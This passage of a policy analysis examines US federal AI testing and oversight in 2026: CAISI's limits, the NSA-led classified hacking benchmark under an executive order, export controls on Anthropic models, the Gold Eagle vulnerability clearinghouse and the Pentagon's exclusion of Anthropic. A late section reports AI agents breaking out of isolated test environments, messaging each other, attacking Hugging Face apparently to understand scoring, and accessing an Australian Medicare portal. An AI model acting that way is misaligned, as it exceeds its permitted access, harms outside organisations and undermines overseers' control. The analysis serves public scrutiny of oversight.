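Companies benefit from CAISI's role because one agreement can serve many agencies. Without it, a developer might face separate requests from the Pentagon, CISA and several laboratories, each with its own security rules. The agencies benefit too, because they can use the relationships CAISI has built with developers since 2024. OpenAI seems to value the arrangement. In June 2026, it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, Hindustan Times reported.

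CAISI doesn't command the people it brings together. According to the founding announcement, members lend their expertise, equipment and other resources, and there is no sign of a common budget. If the Energy Department needs a physicist for weapons work, CAISI can ask to keep her on a test but can't insist. A busy agency could remain a member without sending anyone useful. CAISI's own budget is too small to hire replacements for everyone it borrows.

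CAISI's lack of authority also limits the effect of its tests. Transformer argued that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it. CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government took the model offline in June, yet the results appear to have had little influence on the decision. The secretary of a department on the taskforce can take CAISI's findings to the President or ignore them.

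Companies can also stop cooperating. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, in September 2026, the two companies were not going to let the British institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The British institute has far more money and staff than CAISI, so a bigger budget alone would not secure CAISI's access. A company thinking of withholding a model from CAISI would have to consider its wider relations with Washington. That probably makes a refusal less likely, but it has nothing to do with CAISI's own powers.

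### What the taskforce has produced

When the taskforce was founded, its members were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks together and run joint mock attacks on models. The taskforce seems to have published no report or benchmark in its own name. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 attributes every benchmark it used to universities, OpenAI or CAISI itself.

The taskforce covers chemical weapons, but the chemistry test that became public in October came from CAISI's separate partnership with the company Scale, announced in February 2025. The test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, FedScoop reported. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially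 dangerous.

The taskforce's lack of published work is weak evidence that it has done little. Its specialists are most useful on subjects where the questions and answers are secret, and they may have spent their time improving CAISI's tests without being credited. But outsiders can't tell which agencies now belong to the taskforce, how many tests they have joined, or whether their advice has ever led a company to change a model.

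That makes it difficult to assess a complaint from inside the administration. According to Hindustan Times, some officials thought Trump's June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They could be right about unclassified hacking tests, which CAISI runs. Even a yearly count of the classified tests that taskforce members had joined would help show whether they are right about those too, and NIST could probably publish it without revealing secrets.

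## Classified testing led by an intelligence agency

The officials who complained of duplicated work had in mind Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a second testing system alongside CAISI's, in which the tests are classified and the NSA Director has the final say.

### Who designs the test and who decides

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA Director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of CISA. The tasks and the threshold are secret, but if the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks, the threshold might be 60 correct solutions.

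The text in the Federal Register has one list of officials for designing the test and a different one for applying it.

| Official | Designing the benchmark and threshold | Determining that a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Director | Joint lead, for the Defense Secretary | Decides |
| CISA Director | Joint lead, for the Homeland Security Secretary | Consulted |
| Treasury Secretary | Joint lead | Not named |
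| National Cyber Director | Consulted, for the White House Chief of Staff | Consulted |
| Science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST Director | Consulted, for the Commerce Secretary | Not named |

CAISI's parent institute can therefore comment on the design of the test but has no guaranteed say when the NSA Director applies it. The Director can ask CAISI about a particular model, which it may well have tested already, but doesn't have to. The Treasury is also on the first list but not the second, so Commerce was not singled out.

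The wording is somewhat unclear about what the Director decides. The sentence that gives him "such a determination" follows the passage on the threshold, so it could mean that he sets the threshold, identifies the models that exceed it, or does both. DiMolfetta describes the power as deciding which systems meet the threshold, which is the usual reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both. Commerce is not guaranteed a role under any of these readings.

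### A hypothetical model, from first contact to release

The three leads also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump did not define a trusted partner, but he wanted early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find holes in its own software before criminals could.

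The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The table uses the example of an imaginary company that plans to give its model to trusted partners on 3 March 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Voluntary for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company asks whether its model is covered | Yes |
| 13 January | The company lets the NSA run the classified benchmark | Yes |
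| 27 January | The NSA Director consults the named officials and decides that the model is covered | No |
| 1 February | The company gives the government access | Yes; it could offer fewer than 30 days, or none |
| February | The company and officials choose trusted partners | Yes; the order has no rule for settling disagreements |
| 3 March | Trusted partners receive the model | Yes; section 3 gives nobody the power to stop this |
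| 7 April | The company releases the model to the public | Yes; section 3 doesn't cover this step |

The second step is partly a guess. The order provides for access to covered models, but the NSA needs a way to score a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. The company might offer access early, as here, or send its own test results. If it refused to take part, the NSA could still buy access after the public release, run the benchmark and apply the label.

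The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the order's text lets a company go ahead if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished, or while they and the company still disagree about a fix. But it adds that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do.

That fear is reasonable. Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, but this doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by telling the company to cut off every foreign national's access. The classified tests could not have been ready by then. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute.

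Developers may not be entirely free to choose their partners either. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

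### The dispute before the order

Security officials had been seeking a larger role since the spring. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

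The office also proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, but Commerce officials resisted. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described an administration sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The eventual choice of the NSA fit both earlier plans, since the agency belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

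CAISI was an obvious alternative. Lawfare, a national security law publication, said in May that CAISI had a head start in building the expertise and equipment to test models, but that a role for the intelligence agencies also made sense. But by 11 May, the announcement of CAISI's latest agreements with developers had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

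Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department to have a role, Nextgov reported. He said it would be "insane" to deny the agencies early access to models with strong hacking skills.

Trump was due to sign a first version of the order on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it, while some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. The signed order cut the period to 30 days, which Sacks called a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases.

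The lobbying changed the length of the government's access much more than it changed who was in charge. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. One is the length of access. The other is that the draft had the leads consult the head of NIST, whereas the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST, which gives the Secretary a formal role but no vote. BGR's Sean Cooksey concluded that Sacks had perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but failed in his larger aim, because Trump signed practically the same document.

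### The halt to CAISI's reports

Within about a week of the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted testing to put more weight on security. Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control.

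Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the science adviser on 26 June. He asked that CAISI be free to work alongside other agencies and publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and because CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and did not ask the White House to take the new task away from the agency.

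CAISI's July reports on Chinese models are consistent with a halt that mainly covered American ones. But on 13 August Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials may have been allowing reports on hacking while holding back those on other subjects, or they may have been deciding case by case.

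The White House declared the testing framework complete at the start of August, which removed the original reason for the halt, but the halt continued into November. By then, CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI still publishes some guidance. In the autumn it released ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI wrote them with CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center, which had by then been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The three can evidently work together on public guidance, but this guidance contains no findings about any particular company's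 model.

### The August framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the final version with a group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. A month later, people in the industry were relying largely on their memory of the text.

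Outsiders know about the framework from those people. According to Axios, it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The order's definition instead depends on a measured threshold of hacking ability. It is unclear whether that threshold alone determines which models are covered or whether officials can also consider other dangers, such as biological weapons.

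During the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that the company's own staff could not freely use their model while officials examined it. If so, the review could slow the company's research as well as the model's release. Several officials, rather than one office, would carry out the review.

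Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release. Late versions give testers a better idea of what customers will get. But the order also lets companies ask about models under development, and finding a problem early leaves more time to fix it.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify once the developer publishes the weights. Trump's order contains no such exception. The exclusion spares smaller American developers a review, though Nolan reports a worry that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. It also leaves a gap in security testing. Testing before release matters more for open models because a company can withdraw a closed model or add filters after a bad result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

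Chinese developers probably would not have volunteered anyway, and American testers can download the weights of Chinese open models after release. The exclusion therefore matters most for open models made in the United States. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

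In August, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said he wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that this could mean using a company's online service, running a copy of a model on a government network, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

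On 9 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether, among other things, it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By December, officials were also setting dates with six companies for external auditors and internal controls under a separate voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

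### Does the testing need to be secret?

Supporters of the NSA's role argue that its staff know how real attackers work. A university benchmark can show that a model exploits old browser flaws, but NSA staff could add tasks based on methods they have seen foreign spies use, which nobody without a clearance could write or grade. This argument fits the order well because the order's benchmark covers only hacking, but it would be much weaker for biology or chemistry.

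The agencies also need expert staff, but Trump's order provides no new money. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three leads, has lost a third of its workforce, and that the Treasury understands the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI in general. The NSA has escaped the deepest cuts, so it may end up doing much of the technical work even where the order makes the agencies share responsibility.

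Keeping some of the material secret has clear benefits. If a test showed that a model could break into a common type of router, a detailed report would help criminals until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. Test questions also become less useful once developers can train on them. Max Fenkell of the company Scale, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely shared ones, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general skill.

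However, Scale kept its questions private without classifying them, and the British institute did the same with most of its hacking challenges for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The need for fresh questions therefore justifies hiding the questions, but not the overall scores or the framework, which Trump did not classify. A White House official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

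Cairncross has a better argument for keeping the arrangement informal. He says the technology moves so fast that any formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, so he wants a flexible structure. But officials could publish the framework and revise it whenever they needed to. Publication would also let smaller companies prepare for a review, instead of learning the rules from competitors who took part in the discussions.

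### What developers can contest

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that the programme is less voluntary than it looks. He says a company that declines to hand over its model can still be given the label, which rests on a secret benchmark that the company can't see or challenge.

He is right that section 3 contains no appeal. The order also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer might still argue its case, since the framework is supposed to let it discuss a model's status with officials, who may share their assessments "as appropriate". The wording seems to let the three leads decide together whether to share them, though Budd's letter attributes that decision to the NSA Director. Either way, a company that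 disputes its score depends on officials' goodwill to learn how they calculated it.

The label alone imposes no duty on the company. It could even bring in customers, because in the same order Trump told CISA to help hospitals, local utilities and others get access to covered models where appropriate. But officials could also use the label as a reason to act under other powers, such as export controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That goes further than the order's text, but the Anthropic case shows why a company might not want to test whether the framework is really voluntary.

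The opposite worry is that the government will see too little. Companies can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers refuse, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both criticisms can be correct, because pressure that works on a company with large federal contracts may not work on one without them.

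The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, is concerned that nobody checks the NSA's work. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department funds them, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from the NSA's superiors.

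An outside check would be useful because the NSA also wants to use the models it judges. According to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites, the agency has been using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency with those interests might care more about a model's skill at finding flaws than about getting those flaws fixed quickly. The order requires "appropriate" limits on what the government does with a model during the 30 days, but the details are in the unpublished framework.

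### What the public loses

Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership. She has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. CAISI's reports gave outsiders results they could examine and question. For example, a hospital choosing between two models could compare their published scores.

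The order's text requires very little of that loss. Trump did not tell CAISI to stop testing or publishing, and he allowed officials to share the classified assessments with researchers as well as developers. The NSA could run the secret tests while CAISI published scores from unclassified ones, as Budd wanted. That arrangement would resemble the one Biden set up in 2024 and would need no change to section 3. Cairncross and his colleagues chose a stricter policy, and they could reverse it without the President's signature.

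Even then, some decisions would remain secret, because Trump did not require the NSA to publish a list of covered models. OpenAI rated its model Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, but the public has no right to know whether the NSA Director agreed.

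## Acting together on a model, a company or an incident

When testers find that a model is dangerous, someone with legal power still has to act, because the NSA Director's "covered" label doesn't restrict the model. Other officials control exports, coordinate software repairs, choose suppliers and investigate break-ins, and events in 2026 tested all of these powers.

### The June restrictions on new models

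The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem to have begun with a tip from an American company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the company told senior officials researchers had found a way around the guardrails, which could let a user find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them.

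On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including parts of the NSA.

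Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

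Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had intelligence they didn't share. But agencies coordinated poorly whichever side was right about the danger. CAISI could have tested Anthropic's main claim by giving Fable and a rival model the same code and comparing the results, but it was only peripherally involved in the decision. The NSA was in a position to warn that its staff would lose a tool they were using, but if it did, the warning had no effect.

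Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June in a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The Commerce Department's legal authority was also uncertain. Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give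 the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the directive no longer applies, so a court has less reason to rule on it.

OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, without any such letter. It showed officials what the model could do and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a process for later releases.

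OpenAI announced this on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, so both companies ended up offering an advanced model to partners that the government knew about. An advantage of the informal request was that OpenAI's customers avoided a sudden shutdown. But Anthropic's customer could challenge a written order in court, whereas it is hard to sue over a request that a company has accepted. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it is unclear whether it would have cooperated otherwise.

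### Gold Eagle, from discovery to patch

Holding back a model gives defenders time to repair the software it could attack. In the June order, printed in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for these repairs. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. That was 12 days after the deadline, but Gold Eagle was already receiving reports.

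Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check an open-source program that thousands of companies rely on for logins, and the model finds a flaw. The bank reports the flaw to the clearinghouse, where staff check that it is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Engineers from industry and government then decide how urgent it is relative to others in the queue. The program's maintainers write a patch, perhaps with help. The clearinghouse helps distribute the patch, but the bank and every other user still have to install it.

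Much of this process is decades old. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, a guide from a long-established vulnerability coordination centre, describes similar steps, from discovery and reporting to validation and repair. Gold Eagle is new mainly in the number of flaws that AI models can find and in its attempt to stop several teams from looking for the same ones.

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, but CISA has more of the relevant powers and equipment. Congress has authorised CISA to receive information about flaws in critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the clearinghouse's hub would be the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. CISA already uses a platform of that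 name for reports, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the part that receives them.

This arrangement can work if the Treasury recruits banks and settles disputes while CISA handles the reports. It is less clear who decides when the agencies disagree. Trump made the Treasury the lead, but *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as managing the clearinghouse together. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle used "existing authorities and resources", so none of the three gained new powers or money from it.

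The NSA's interest in using software flaws for spying is also a problem. The government has a separate process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies discover, but Trump's order does not specify whether the NSA may use a flaw before its patch is ready if a company has reported it to the clearinghouse. Even a small suspicion that the NSA might do so could lead a foreign software supplier to report flaws elsewhere. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* makes the broader point that success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to share what it finds.

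Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms from some lawsuits when they share information on threats, but it was due to expire in September 2026. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the law. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a court might later order a company to hand over its vulnerability data, and advised companies to check that the law protects what they share.

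Taking part in Gold Eagle may become less voluntary for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said regulators could refer to Gold Eagle in future guidance on how banks should manage software flaws. It also noted that the White House had not explained how private companies would join.

Some security specialists doubt that a central body can do the job. Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, argues that no single order of patching can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A flaw in software for medical scanners might be an emergency for the hospital and irrelevant to the bank. Luta also counts three private efforts, launched within about a month, that overlap with Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts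 interviewed thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations set priorities. The clearinghouse could help by ranking flaws according to how easily attackers can use them, leaving each organisation to judge how exposed its own systems are.

A central collection of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. At launch, officials were still building a way to pass the details to the people who needed them without leaks. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that a cyber incident hit systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in November. The incident may make companies more cautious about what they send to the department, though it doesn't mean Gold Eagle was breached.

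### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Record reported that officials planned to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. By then, the Defense Department, one of the clearinghouse's partners, had spent four months removing Anthropic's products from its own systems.

The dispute began with a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agreement was worth $200 million, and Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

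| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude under a special usage policy |
| September 2025 | The Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announce that they will exclude Anthropic |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth makes a formal finding and notifies Anthropic under two laws |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside the designation under one law |
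| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other, by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the full court to refuse |

The 2025 dates come from Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported the government's reply.

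The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a "supply chain risk" differently. The law in the California case covers an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge decided that this did not describe a supplier enforcing its usage limits in good faith. The other law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three appeals judges held that Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

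Her warning matters for the rest of the government because the majority's reading would let the Pentagon exclude a company for the same trained refusals that CAISI tests as safeguards. Nearly all frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the ruling gives the Pentagon a possible case against any of them.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the ruling applies only to Defense Department work and doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. CAISI could therefore keep testing Anthropic's models under its own agreement. The NSA's use of Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth's finding, is harder to explain because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately, but the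 NSA's use suggests that some separate decisions were possible.

Trump created a formal route for such decisions in NSPM-11 on 5 June. Under the memorandum, the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems are responsible for ending offending companies' contracts. They can do so for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Each official decides for different systems, so two agencies can judge the same company differently without breaking the rule.

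An agency head can also make exceptions lasting up to a year, for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The head must personally report each exception to the White House science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days, but doesn't need their approval. This lets the White House keep track of exceptions without delaying urgent ones. Commerce gets no such report, so CAISI might examine a model without knowing that another agency was testing it too.

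The exception for testing is sensible, because the government has good reason to examine models from a company it distrusts. Sharing threat intelligence with an excluded company is also useful, because foreign spies will still try to steal its weights. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connects the waiver to the NSA's use of Mythos. But the memorandum doesn't make clear whether Hegseth or the Director of National Intelligence should sign a waiver for the NSA, which answers to both. A waiver under NSPM-11 also might not lift an exclusion that Hegseth imposed under a procurement law.

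Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the administration could use the termination clause to try again if it lost in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, considered that a long shot and saw the clause as preparation for future disputes and for the wider problem of depending on one supplier. Both could be right about different contracts, since much depends on the terms each agency negotiates.

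In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, agencies could try to end its contracts for convenience. A win would do more for the Pentagon's contractors, which currently can't use Claude in their work for the department.

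### When a company's own agents break in

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Its technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Before then, OpenAI could not have told any agency who was behind the attack.

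METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. An agency that had only a report of a break-in might therefore have looked for a criminal or a foreign spy. It would have needed OpenAI's records to identify the real cause.

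OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, so it had known for between 10 and 40 days. Unless Australian officials had noticed the access themselves, they depended on OpenAI to tell them.

Breach-reporting laws often put the duty to report on the victim. Australian privacy law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal data to report a serious breach. In the United States, a 2022 law directs CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours. These laws make sense when the attacker is a criminal who would never report the crime, but they work less well when the attacker is an AI system operated by a known company that has a full record of what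 happened.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only under narrow conditions. It is doubtful that either break-in qualified. Federal law placed no general duty on AI developers to report such incidents. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force is studying incident reporting more broadly.

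Trump's June directives were a poor fit too. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but the term doesn't appear again in the published text. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack, but it doesn't clearly cover a working system that attacks someone else. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would find it difficult to bring such a case here, because federal hacking law generally requires intent and OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face.

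Officials completed the new testing framework weeks after the break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it would not necessarily have helped either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. A high score on the classified benchmark could alert officials that a model would be dangerous if it escaped, but it wouldn't show whether a company's test environment is secure.

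Anthropic had the same problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. On 26 August, OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. These are useful, but unlike Congress, outside researchers can't compel a company to hand over evidence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

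A single federal contact for these incidents would make it easier for agencies to divide the work. CISA could help the victim, the NSA could check for foreign involvement, and CAISI could work out why the model behaved as it did. A reporting deadline would also help. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare access within 72 hours of learning about it, officials would have known at least a week sooner. A deadline would not have helped between June and August, because OpenAI did not yet know about the access.

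## Coordination from the White House

CISA, the NSA and CAISI belong to three different departments, so only the President can order all of them to share a single contact for AI incidents. He leaves most such questions to his White House staff, who can call the departments together, press them to compromise and bring him any remaining dispute. Departments usually cooperate because they expect him to back his staff.

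White House staff have little legal power of their own. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, the Commerce Secretary had to sign the letter because his department administers export controls. White House offices are also small. Congress limits the professional staff of the National Security Council (NSC) to 200, including people on loan from agencies, and the administration cut the staff sharply in 2025. White House officials can decide which agency should test a model, but they don't have the people to test it themselves.

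### Four offices with a say over AI

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the President on questions that involve the military, foreign policy and intelligence. Officials from each department first discuss a dispute in an NSC working committee. If they can't agree, the question goes to their deputy secretaries, then to the secretaries, and finally to the President. If Commerce wanted to cut off a model that the NSA was using, as happened in June, a meeting of deputies would let the Pentagon object first. The meeting would also take time, which matters if the danger is urgent. By law, the Treasury and Energy secretaries sit on the council, but the Commerce Secretary attends only by invitation.

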